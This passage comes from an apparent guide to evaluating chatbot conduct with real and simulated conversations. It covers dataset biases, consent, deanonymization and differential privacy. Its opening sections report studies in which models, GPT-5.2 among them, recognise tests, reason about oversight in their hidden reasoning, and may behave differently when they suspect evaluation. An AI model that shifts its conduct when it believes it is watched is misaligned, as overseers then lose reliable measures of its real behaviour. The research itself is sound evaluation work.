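A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also had monitors read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before its replies. One monitor looked for what the researchers call metagaming, which is reasoning about the oversight process, such as how somebody would check or grade the work. Another looked for explicit statements that the model was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

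| Source of transcripts | Classified as an evaluation when asked | Reasoning about oversight | States that its alignment is under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 29.06% | 0% |
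| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 16.91% | 0% |
| AIME (mathematics contest) | 99.93% | 1.46% | 0% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0.84% | 0% |

The measures can give very different results, as the mathematics contest shows. GPT-5.2 identified nearly every transcript as a test when asked, but in the original runs its reasoning touched on oversight in fewer than 2% of cases. Its reasoning touched on oversight in more than 60% of cases on the tests for scheming, which give a model an opportunity to deceive its developers and where thinking about oversight would distort the result most.

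These figures don't transfer directly to tests of everyday ethical behaviour. None of the six groups consists of ordinary harmful requests or pleas for advice. The copy's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious signs of format, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. A crafted question about a quarrel with a sister has no such signs. The copy also saw the finished transcript, whereas the original model had seen only part of it when it started its reply. An evaluator with a crafted set of moral questions should measure the set's recognition rate directly rather than assume it is near 100%.

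#### How recognition can bias a result

Recognition does no harm if the model behaves the same either way. If it doesn't, the test measures the wrong thing. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a model gives bad advice in 3% of its replies normally but in only 1% when it takes the prompt for a test. On a crafted set that it always recognises, the tester will find a failure rate of 1%. In real traffic, where it takes perhaps 5% of prompts for tests, the rate will be

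$$0.05 \times 1\% + 0.95 \times 3\% = 2.9\%$$

or nearly three times as high. A larger crafted set would only estimate the wrong 1% more precisely.

Models may behave worse when they recognise a test, although most discussion assumes they behave better. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, argue that models learn to please the people they talk to, so a model that recognises a safety researcher may misbehave because the researcher seems to be looking for misbehaviour. When they trained models to be more sycophantic, the models became more sensitive to signs of a test. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a wish to please causes the misbehaviour, and their attempt to distinguish this explanation from the alternative by looking inside a model was inconclusive. For now, evaluators can't safely assume that a model looks better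 than it is when it recognises a test.

Telling a model that it is talking to a real user does not reliably stop it from classifying a prompt as a test. Baek and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher and the other in the style of an ordinary person, and attached programming questions to them. Even when told in the system prompt that they were in deployment, the models tested answered "evaluation" in 15% to 55% of cases. The researcher's style raised the figure by 13 to 27 percentage points, whatever the system prompt. For three models that come in versions with and without step-by-step reasoning, the reasoning version recognised tests 9 to 31 percentage points more often.

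Baek and colleagues treat any figure well above zero as a sign that the models did not believe the instruction. The models were right not to believe it, because these were tests and a language model had written even the "ordinary" paragraphs. The experiment shows that a false statement about deployment doesn't stop models from recognising an artificial prompt, but not how often they would doubt a true statement.

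Testers sometimes count how often a model mentions being tested because this is easy to do, but it probably misses a good deal. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked at the internal activity of six open models, the numbers a model computes on the way to its reply. They took the difference in activity between prompts that mention a real user and prompts that mention an AI evaluator, and used it to score how test-like other prompts were. In every model, at its best layer, these scores separated real WildChat messages from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. This means that a randomly chosen test question would score as more test-like than a randomly chosen WildChat message more than 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the honesty test contained no sign of awareness of being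 tested.

A score of 0.7 is far from perfect, many layers did worse, and the method may partly be detecting differences in format. The internal scores barely predicted which replies would mention a test. But when the researchers pushed the models' internal activity in the test-like direction, three of the models mentioned tests more often, so that direction has something to do with the idea of a test. If a model's replies don't mention testing, that doesn't show it took the prompts for real.

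### Simulated users

Some testers try to get closer to real use by having a language model play the user, as in Anthropic's multi-turn tests, described earlier. Unlike a fixed prompt, a simulated user can respond to what the chatbot says and keep the conversation going for as long as the test requires, but it may not behave like a person.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, using the same AI agent. They scored each simulator's similarity to people from 0 to 100, averaging across six measures: style, how it gave information, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success with it and its ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when separate groups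 of people were scored against one another.

The simulators were too polite and helpful. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while a person might start by saying only that they need help with a return. This made the tasks easier for the agent, which completed 63.6% of them with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

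The people in this study weren't real users either, because they were paid to play customers. Somebody whose own holiday is at stake would probably be less patient, so the true gap may well be larger.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing 24 simulators with the real users in WildChat. The researchers gave each simulator the goal of a real conversation, to write either code or a text, and had it pursue that goal with a chatbot. A language model then described how each real and simulated user had behaved. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and calculated how differently real and simulated users were spread across them, on a scale where zero means no difference.

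Two samples of real users differed by 0.03 for coding and 0.02 for writing. The best simulators differed from real users by 0.25 for coding and 0.41 for writing. The 0.41 understates the usual gap because that simulator had been trained on WildChat itself, and the best of the others scored 0.47. A classifier using the descriptions could tell real users from simulated ones between 91% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator.

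In the coding conversations, the researchers looked more closely at Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best simulators. It reproduced the way users reject a solution and ask for another, but not their terse, businesslike orders, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users rarely showed. The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. When the researchers compared the raw text of the conversations instead of the descriptions, the simulators looked much closer to real users. The researchers attributed this to shared subject matter and vocabulary.

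This excess of openness could be a serious problem in tests of ethical behaviour. A woman might ask a chatbot for a strict diet and mention only in her sixth message that she has been in hospital for an eating disorder. A simulator given her story may well mention the hospital stay in the first message, where even a chatbot that often misses warning signs will detect it.

Better instructions may not be enough to make a simulator behave like a person. Zhou and colleagues gave one simulator their findings and instructed it to act more like a person. On 50 tasks, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

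The choice of real conversations also matters when they are used to train simulated users, because it can determine whether a test finds one chatbot better than another. Suh and Chang trained seven simulators, one on each of their collections, and had them bring the same 100 school mathematics problems to the same two chatbots. One chatbot solved 9.6% of the problems with the simulator trained on the smaller WildChat release and 26.8% with the one trained on ShareChat. The two chatbots performed about equally with the WildChat simulator, solving 9.6% and 10.0% of the problems, but with the ShareGPT simulator one solved 24.8% and the other 14.4%.

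Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks. If the ranking of the models changes, the evaluator should trust the results from people.

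## Where real conversations come from and whom they leave out

An evaluator who works for a chatbot's developer can usually sample the company's own logs. Everyone else has to use a public collection of conversations or record them from a small deployment of their own. Each of these sources over-represents some people and leaves out others.

Most public collections, like WildChat, began by offering users free access in return for permission to publish their conversations. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues offered 25 models on a website that includes Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two replies to the same prompt. *Search Arena* (2025) describes one of the Arena's later releases, which covers models that search the web. Other researchers gather conversations that users have already made public, as Yan, Nguyen and colleagues did in *ShareChat* (2025). The best-documented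 example from a small deployment is *EduWild* (2026), by Liu, Xiao and colleagues, which covers chatbots that teachers set up for their own students and colleagues.

| Source | How the conversations were obtained | Size and dates | What it records | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | Free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1,039,785 conversations, April 2023 to May 2024 | Text, time, model, country and state, scrambled internet address | Users' age, sex and occupation; people unwilling to publish |
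| WildChat-4.8M | The same service with newer models | 3,199,860 conversations in the non-toxic version, to July 2025 | As above | 1.54 million conversations labelled toxic, which only the full version includes |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free site for trying and comparing models | 1,000,000 conversations, April to August 2023 | Text, model, language, automatic moderation labels | Most everyday users; visitors' votes |
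| Arena Human Preference 140K | Comparisons on the same site | About 140,000 conversations, April to July 2025 | Text and votes | Most everyday users |
| Search Arena | Comparisons of models with web search | About 24,000 conversations over seven weeks | Text, and votes for about half | Most uses other than looking things up |
| ShareChat | Links that users had shared, found through the Internet Archive | 142,808 conversations, April 2023 to October 2025 | Text; for some chatbots also times, sources or visible reasoning | Whatever users kept to themselves |
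| OpenAI's logs, as sampled by Williams and colleagues | Ordinary use of ChatGPT | About 1.3 million conversations, August 2025 to March 2026 | Full text and the model's reasoning, for OpenAI only | Several kinds of traffic, described below |
| EduWild | Logs of teachers' chatbots, with consent | 1,744 conversations, February 2025 to July 2026 | Text, times and the teacher's instructions | Under-18s; any way to link one user's conversations |

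### WildChat

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind, but notes that nobody knows how representative its anonymous users are. The dataset's country field lets researchers select users from one country. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used it to select Australian users, but cautions that WildChat may over-represent certain kinds of user.

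Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with the logs of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They grouped about 12,000 people who used Copilot between April and September 2024 by how many days they were active. A language model sorted each conversation by subject and by what the user wanted done, and did the same for WildChat conversations from before September 2024. The table gives the share of conversations on some of the subjects.

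| Subject | Copilot, light users (1–10 days) | Copilot, heavy users (26 days or more) | WildChat, light users (1–10 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

WildChat's mix of subjects was closer to that of Copilot's heavy users (a distance of 0.19, where zero means an identical mix) than to that of its light users (0.28). Even WildChat's light users wrote more fiction and code than Copilot's heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat has too many "power users", probably because people reached it through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that mainly attracts people who work with them.

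Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it is attached to a search engine. Simple factual look-ups made up 62% of its conversations at the start of the period, so part of the gap between Copilot and WildChat reflects the product rather than its users. Even so, an evaluator who samples WildChat should expect to find too many failures in fiction and too few in everyday questions, such as those about a boiler or a holiday.

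Free, anonymous access may also attract sensitive or disallowed requests that people would rather not make from an account in their own name. A comparison by Yan and colleagues gives this some support. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in the first release of WildChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.9% in ShareChat. But none of these collections is ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so the figures don't show how far WildChat differs from it.

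The comparison with Copilot can't settle this, because Hicke and Tomlinson used the version of WildChat-4.8M that excludes toxic conversations, which make up about a third of the full set. Anyone who used that version to estimate how often a chatbot mishandles hateful or sexual requests would get a low figure even if the chatbot handled them badly.

The later data have a different problem. From September 2024, the number of conversations rises in huge spikes, which Hicke and Tomlinson traced largely to programs repeatedly sending the same instructions with new material attached. They counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters. By this definition, 774 templates account for 39% of WildChat-4.8M. Some are for checking job advertisements or translating recipes. The most common, with 200,698 conversations, tells the model that it is an AI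 named Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) suggests that somebody was running an online bot on the free service.

Bulk prompts can badly distort a failure rate. Suppose a model never fails on templated tasks, such as translating a recipe, but fails in 0.10% of other conversations. If 39% of the sample is templated, the measured rate drops to 0.061%, although the model treats people no better. The first release ends before the spikes in bulk prompts, so it is safer for evaluators who can accept older conversations.

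### Arena visitors

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that Chatbot Arena picks two models and shows visitors their names only after they vote for a reply. This is a good way to compare models, but it attracts people who are interested in doing that. According to Zheng and colleagues, most of the site's users are hobbyists and researchers who want to try the latest models. Traffic to Search Arena rose when developers updated a model or the site made an announcement, and fell at weekends.

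The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) cautions that visitors to such sites may write shorter, simpler prompts than they would for a real task. A visitor who types "How do I hide a body?" may only want to see which model refuses. That request is real in that nobody assigned it, but it is closer to a crafted prompt than to a request from someone who needs help.

LMSYS-Chat-1M is a better source of provocative prompts than of conversations with people in difficulty. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 of its million conversations, 33,968 of them for sexual content and only 863 for self-harm. The tool misses many cases, so the true numbers are probably higher, but an evaluator studying how models care for vulnerable users would still find few relevant conversations.

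The prompts also depend on which model people were talking to. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined the 777,453 English conversations in the set. The moderation tool flagged between 0.20% and 7.03% of opening messages as harassment or hate, depending on the model. Users wrote these messages before the model had replied, so its behaviour in the conversation can't explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues attribute it mainly to the kinds of users each model attracts, though people may also tailor their prompts to the model they have chosen. Repeated prompts account for part of the difference, since removing them cut the ratio of the highest share to the lowest from about 36 to about 15.

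An evaluator who keeps only the conversations with one model also limits the sample to that model's users. Nearly half of the conversations in the whole set are with Vicuna-13B, because it was the site's default. The evaluator also can't restrict the sample to conversations where the site assigned the models at random, because the release doesn't mark them.

The newer Arena data include users' votes, but researchers shouldn't treat these votes as judgements of the model's conduct. For example, a user who asks whether he was right to shout at his mother may well vote for the reply that says he was.

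### Conversations people chose to show

ShareChat is useful to evaluators because its users were talking to the actual products and weren't writing for a research project. Its conversations are also longer, averaging 4.62 turns, compared with 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.61 in the non-toxic WildChat-4.8M.

A conversation could enter ShareChat only if the user had created a public link to it and the Internet Archive had a record of that link. Yan and colleagues expect users to share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, which would help to explain the low rate of flagged messages. Few people will publish a conversation about their own drinking, for example. But some people probably share a reply because it is outrageous, so it's hard to say whether a failure rate from ShareChat would be too low or too high.

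The collection contains 102,740 conversations with ChatGPT, 17,305 with Perplexity, 14,415 with Grok, 7,402 with Gemini and 946 with Claude. A failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations has about a 39% chance of not appearing among Claude's 946. The records give times for every turn with ChatGPT and Grok, but not with the other three. Biswas and Lin (2026) had to leave Claude out of *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, their study of how users check answers, because its records didn't fit their method.

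### What developers' logs exclude

A developer's logs are larger and more recent than anything public, but the part available for testing is not the whole of the traffic. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and only conversations with the "Thinking" models, which reason before they reply. They also excluded:

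- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in the user's history
- OpenAI's own employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organisations
- the API, through which other companies' software uses the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't process

They point out that their failure rates best represent this filtered traffic. Leaving out employees probably improves the sample, since staff often test the product. The other exclusions are more concerning. A woman who wants to ask about a lump or an affair has good reason to use a Temporary Chat, and people who opt out of data use may differ from those who never look at the setting. The sample also leaves out the API, so it can't show how the model behaves inside another company's companionship or tutoring app, and it leaves out attachments, so it would miss failures like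 the invented total for travel expenses.

Another developer's logs will have different gaps. The Copilot data, for instance, cover only people who used the English-language interface. Readers of a developer's prevalence figure therefore need to know which traffic was eligible for the sample before they consider the sample's size.

### Separating users from testers

Evaluators can learn much more from small deployments about who was talking and why. The teachers in EduWild were taking an online course about AI in higher education, and each had to build at least one chatbot. Liu and colleagues logged 1,744 conversations. They removed four by their own team, eight with a chatbot that had no clear educational purpose and six that were empty, which left 1,726.

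Nearly half of these conversations were not real use. The teachers who had built the chatbots held 741, and other teachers on the course, trying out their colleagues' work, held 85. Only 900 came from the intended users, mostly students. To identify the intended users' conversations, Liu and colleagues first picked out the chatbots that were in use, meaning that the chatbot's author had published it and at least one anonymous visitor had reached it through a shared link. Only 35 of the 217 chatbots qualified.

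The median number of messages was seven for both authors and end users, so message counts would not have separated the groups. End users typically stayed longer (3.2 minutes, compared with 1.3 for authors) and took longer to reply (59 seconds, compared with 33). They also came back after a break of more than half an hour in 12.4% of conversations, compared with 3.2% for authors, as one would expect if students return to a chatbot while working on an assignment. Liu and colleagues kept all three groups in the dataset but measured failures only on the end users' conversations.

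Even these 900 conversations are a narrow sample. Five chatbots account for 56.4% of them, and half of the 35 chatbots have fewer than ten each. Liu and colleagues therefore give every chatbot equal weight in later analyses. This is a sensible way to learn about a typical chatbot, but it doesn't measure prevalence, which counts every conversation equally. The logs also have no user identifiers, so one student could have produced many of the conversations.

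Public collections rarely separate tests cleanly from ordinary use. An evaluator can label a few hundred conversations by hand and report how many look like tests. Evaluators shouldn't try to remove every test, because ordinary users also test chatbots, as Williams and colleagues noticed in their ChatGPT sample.

### Other checks before use

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that removing exact duplicates from WildChat-4.8M reduced its 3,199,860 conversations by about a tenth. Another 758,979 were also in the first WildChat release, so anyone who combines the two releases has to remove the overlap.

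If a thousand people ask the same question, an estimate of prevalence should count all thousand. The scrambled internet addresses can help distinguish them from one person with a script. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped addresses that had more than 161 conversations or appeared in more than three countries, states or languages. These 3,099 addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the set. Some were probably shared networks, such as a university's, so the filter also removes genuine users.

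**Templates.** The number of conversations removed as templates depends heavily on how a template is defined. Hicke and Tomlinson looked for 500 identical characters. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* looked for repeated sequences of seven words, which cut the remaining English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830. A filter this strict could easily delete real requests, such as those that open with "Am I in the wrong for not". *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a more careful rule, which removes a conversation only if its first seven words occur at least 50 times and its first twelve at least 15 times. The evaluator should read a sample of the deleted conversations and report the failure rate with and without the filter.

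A dataset of conversations cleaned for another study may lack those a safety test needs. For *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), researchers excluded jailbreak attempts, explicit requests and conversations that the model refused at once. *Towards User Simulators* describes removing conversations in which users pasted a made-up chat history into their first message to get round the service's restrictions. Both choices suited the studies' purposes, but a test of refusals should include all the excluded conversations.

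English makes up about 46% of the first WildChat release, 62% of ShareChat and 78% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Many studies keep only the English part, so their failure rates apply only to English speakers. ShareChat is the most useful of the three for Japanese, which accounts for 18% of its conversations.

Published descriptions of a dataset can disagree about when its conversations took place, so the evaluator should read the dates from the records themselves. *A paradox of AI fluency* dates the start of WildChat-4.8M to 9 April 2023, while Hicke and Tomlinson date it to 9 March. The models in the dataset range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini. The model version matters because everything a user writes after the first message responds to what that model said. For example, "No, I told you she's vegetarian" responds to a mistake that a newer model might not have made. Opening messages avoid this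 problem, but they can't show how a model behaves late in a conversation.

Logs also go out of date because the mix of users changes. Over six months in 2024, the share of simple look-ups in Copilot fell from 62% to 49%. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individuals had hardly changed their habits and most of the shift came from new users who wanted different things. A log collected before those users arrived can't represent them.

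## Collecting and using conversation logs ethically

An evaluator who has found a suitable set of conversations still has to decide whether it is right to use them. The people who wrote them wanted help with something and were probably not thinking about research, and most will never learn that their words were used in a test.

### Permission

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked users for consent more directly than most when they collected the conversations in *WildChat*. A first screen explained what data the service would collect, how the researchers might use and share it, and that they might keep it for as long as necessary. A second screen asked users to agree "that my data may be published or shared". Users had to accept both before they could reach the chatbot.

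However, people agreed to publication before they had typed anything. Someone who agreed while looking for help with a cover letter might have been asking about a miscarriage a month later. About 30% of WildChat's users were also in Russia, China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. This weakens the usual reply that the second screen was short and clear, and that anyone who disliked it could have used ChatGPT itself.

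According to Lin and colleagues, the website of the Vicuna demonstration, the source of ToxicChat's messages, carried a notice that the service collected dialogues and reserved the right to distribute them under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse them. Zheng and colleagues likewise treated acceptance of their site's terms of use as consent. Visitors who never read the terms did not consent in the ordinary sense. In the researchers' defence, these sites were free, anonymous and plainly experimental, so visitors had less reason to expect privacy than customers of a commercial product. That may justify collecting the messages, but it is a weak reason to publish them.

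Yan and colleagues built ShareChat from public links without asking the users. They didn't bypass any passwords, and an ethics board approved the work. They argue that WildChat's users may have written differently because they knew researchers were watching. But someone who posts a link for eight friends on Discord has chosen only those readers, and probably doesn't know that the Internet Archive may record the address. Yan and colleagues could reply that these users chose to share the conversation after it ended, when they knew what was in it. This is a good reply for links posted on a public page, but not for links meant only for friends, and the archive doesn't show whom a link was meant for.

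Developers rely mostly on account settings for permission to use conversations. In ChatGPT's consumer accounts, the setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models is on until the user turns it off, so the company's sample includes people who never made a choice. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company removed account identifiers, published only aggregate findings and was looking for harmful behaviour before a release. These points count in its favour, and many users would probably accept the search for harmful behaviour as a kind of improvement. The argument weakens as the data are shared more widely, because leaving the setting on doesn't amount to letting a university read the conversation.

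The last option is to ask people to donate their conversations. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser extension that collects conversations with open models and gives donors 24 hours to delete any before publication. Removing the extension stops further sharing but doesn't delete conversations already donated. In the interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), participants picked three of their ChatGPT conversations and could blur anything private before showing them to the researchers.

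The main objection to donation is that people give conversations they don't mind showing, so a test of how chatbots treat people in distress might receive few relevant ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for every conversation from a randomly chosen week, letting donors remove whatever they like, and reporting how much donors removed. Donation is still the best of these forms of permission because donors can see what they are agreeing to publish.

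### What people disclose, and about whom

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) measured how much personal information WildChat's users had disclosed. They drew 5,000 English conversations, one per IP address, and used a commercial tool to detect personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, email addresses and account numbers. GPT-4 then labelled each conversation by task and by sensitive topic. The researchers checked 20 conversations for each label and dropped the labels that were right less than 70% of the time. On average, the task labels were right about 89% of the time and the remaining topic labels about 87%.

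The tool found personally identifiable information (PII) in more than 70% of the queries, even though WildChat's creators had already run software to remove it. It found PII in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, where few people would expect it. Almost 15% of queries mentioned something sensitive that isn't PII, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

The 70% figure includes queries that exposed nobody, because the tool also counted organisations and characters in stories, and sometimes mistook program code for a web address. On the other hand, the researchers discarded the category for passport numbers as unreliable, and one string in it was a real passport number. None of the strings labelled as international bank account numbers was one, but most were secret keys to online services.

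Many of the disclosures concern someone other than the user, who can't consent on that person's behalf. People pasted in work emails and private messages word for word, and one user supplied a student's mark for a recommendation letter.

Evaluators can protect the people whom users mention at least as carefully as the users themselves, and can drop conversations containing another person's private messages unless the test depends on them. They can't ask the people mentioned for consent, since tracking them down would itself be an intrusion. They also can't delete every conversation that mentions someone else, because nearly every request for moral advice does. A woman who asks whether to report her brother for benefit fraud, for example, has to describe him.

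Collecting children's conversations needs separate consideration. WildChat had no user accounts, so nobody can tell which of its users were under 18. A small deployment can exclude minors, as EduWild did.

### Why removing names is not enough

WildChat contains 68 languages, but Zhao and colleagues listed only ten in which they removed personally identifiable information. They concluded that it was not feasible to trace a conversation to an individual, because internet addresses were scrambled and locations were no finer than a state. They acknowledged, however, that researchers could use the scrambled addresses and browser details to link one user's conversations. Linking conversations is easy; for example, *AI Fiction in the Wild* follows one user's revisions of the same story over ten days in June and July. Each additional linked conversation adds details that could identify the writer.

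Language models have made it much cheaper to identify a person from such details. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews that an AI had conducted with 1,250 professionals, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A model picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and a second model searched the web for matching publications. Li checked by hand the matches rated most confident and accepted six. Some were dissertations, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

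The interviewees had described how they used AI, and some had criticised colleagues or doubted their own skills. Li asked Anthropic to take the data down, tell the participants and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce interviews included the line "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Participants who read that could reasonably have expected more protection. Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

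*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Wen and Li couldn't tell how many matches they had missed because they had no list of the true identities. They therefore had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, removed the names, and asked 15 configurations of language models to identify each person. The five best configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three open models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web.

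An attacker could also usually tell which guesses to trust, because when the six strongest configurations with web search reported high confidence, they were right 89% to 97% of the time. Masking the names of things such as places and organisations didn't help much. In a sample of interviews that models had previously identified, 85.3% were still identified by at least one model after masking. Instructions to respect privacy cut successful identifications on a test sample from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the replies that withheld the name, the model had already found it.

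These people were unusually easy to find, because Wen and Li chose them from a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and link to their own websites. Each interviewee also contributes about 800 words to the artificial interviews, while the user in the median WildChat conversation writes 45. Most WildChat users are therefore much safer than these figures suggest. But WildChat's first release covers 204,736 IP addresses, so an attacker who could name one user in a thousand would still expose about 200 people.

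An attacker who already has some of a person's writing has another way to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched users of the forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles and concluded that obscurity no longer protects people who write under a pseudonym.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, ran a similar test on chatbot users. They assumed that a provider had a user's earlier conversations and tried to recognise later, anonymous ones from the text alone. They correctly linked at least one conversation for up to 10% of WildChat users and for 50% to 75% of software developers in a set of coding conversations. They limited false matches to 10% of users who had no earlier history. Software that rewrote the prompts to hide their style made almost no difference.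 The method links a conversation to an account rather than a name, but the provider often knows whose account it is.

De-identification is still worth doing because it stops casual readers from recognising a neighbour, but it doesn't make conversations safe to give to everyone. The risk of re-identification also grows with time. Li points out that a scientist who can't be identified today may become identifiable once the paper they described in the interview is published.

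### Who may read the conversations

Lin and colleagues labelled the ToxicChat messages themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers, because the messages might still contain personal details. They agreed beforehand to read toxic material, which is important for the annotators' sake. They also sent the messages to two outside moderation services and considered this harmless.

Evaluators who send conversations to a commercial judge model disclose them to the company that runs it. The same is true when the model under test runs on its developer's computers. Running an open model on the team's own machine avoids this. Otherwise, the team needs a contract that prohibits the company from keeping the text, and the consent form should name the company.

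#### When someone is in danger

A team that reads conversation logs will eventually find one in which someone is planning suicide or describing violence against a child. The team's duty then depends largely on whether it can still help.

A conversation in a public log may be two years old, and the team usually has no way to contact the writer. Trying to identify the person with the methods above could expose them or send the police to the wrong home, and ShareChat's licence forbids trying. Whoever reads the log should take the case to the ethics board, which can decide whether to alert the dataset's maintainers. If the log contains a working password or a passport number, the team should report it without hesitation. Mireshghallah and colleagues told WildChat's maintainers about the sensitive examples they had found.

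A team that runs its own chatbot, by contrast, may be able to act in time. Before the first conversation, it has to decide who will see an alert, how quickly, and what that person will do. In some countries and professions, there is also a legal duty to report certain dangers, particularly those facing children. The worst arrangement is for users to believe somebody is watching when nobody is. If the team reads the logs once a month, the chat page should say so and give an emergency number.

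Automatic detection of emergencies can help, but a person has to check the alerts. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a real emergency, and a detector catches 90% of emergencies but also flags 1% of the other conversations. In 1,000 conversations it will raise about eleven alerts, and on average fewer than one will be real. Sending the police to all eleven would do serious harm.

### Learning from logs without reading them

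*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study its users' conversations without staff reading them. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private information. The system groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details, and another model deletes any cluster whose description still contains some. Here "private" includes anything that would identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people.

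In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the clusters Clio produced contained private information. On almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time. Anthropic has also used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam, which no single conversation would have revealed.

Clio's protections depend on how well the models follow instructions, and an audit of ordinary conversations doesn't show what a determined attacker could extract. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack on such systems. The minimum cluster size also relies on the accounts in a cluster belonging to different people, but one person can open many accounts.

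The same minimum makes Clio a poor tool for measuring rare failures. *CLIOPATRA* gives the example of discarding clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a million, so Clio would drop it even if the summaries described it perfectly.

#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee in place of trust in a model's discretion. It limits how much any one record can change what gets published. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. Let *M* be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible outputs,

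$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for the bound to fail. Suppose ε is 1, δ is 0, and results published without a man's conversation in the data would have a 1% chance of making his employer suspect he drinks. Including his conversation can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, whatever else the employer knows and however capable future models become.

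Differential privacy has little effect on the accuracy of a failure rate measured over many conversations. Suppose a chatbot gave harmful replies in 70 of 100,000 conversations. One conversation can change the count by at most one, so random Laplace noise with a scale of 1 is enough for ε = 1. The noise stays within ±3 95% of the time, so the published rate would usually fall between 0.067% and 0.073%. For a group of 300 users with two failures, however, the same noise would make the result useless.

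The privacy guarantee applies to a single record, which in *Urania* is one conversation, so someone with many conversations gets weaker protection. If one user could contribute up to 20 harmful replies, protecting the user rather than each conversation would require 20 times as much noise, which could shift a count of 70 by up to 60 in either direction. Using only one conversation per person avoids the extra noise, but the result then describes users instead of traffic.

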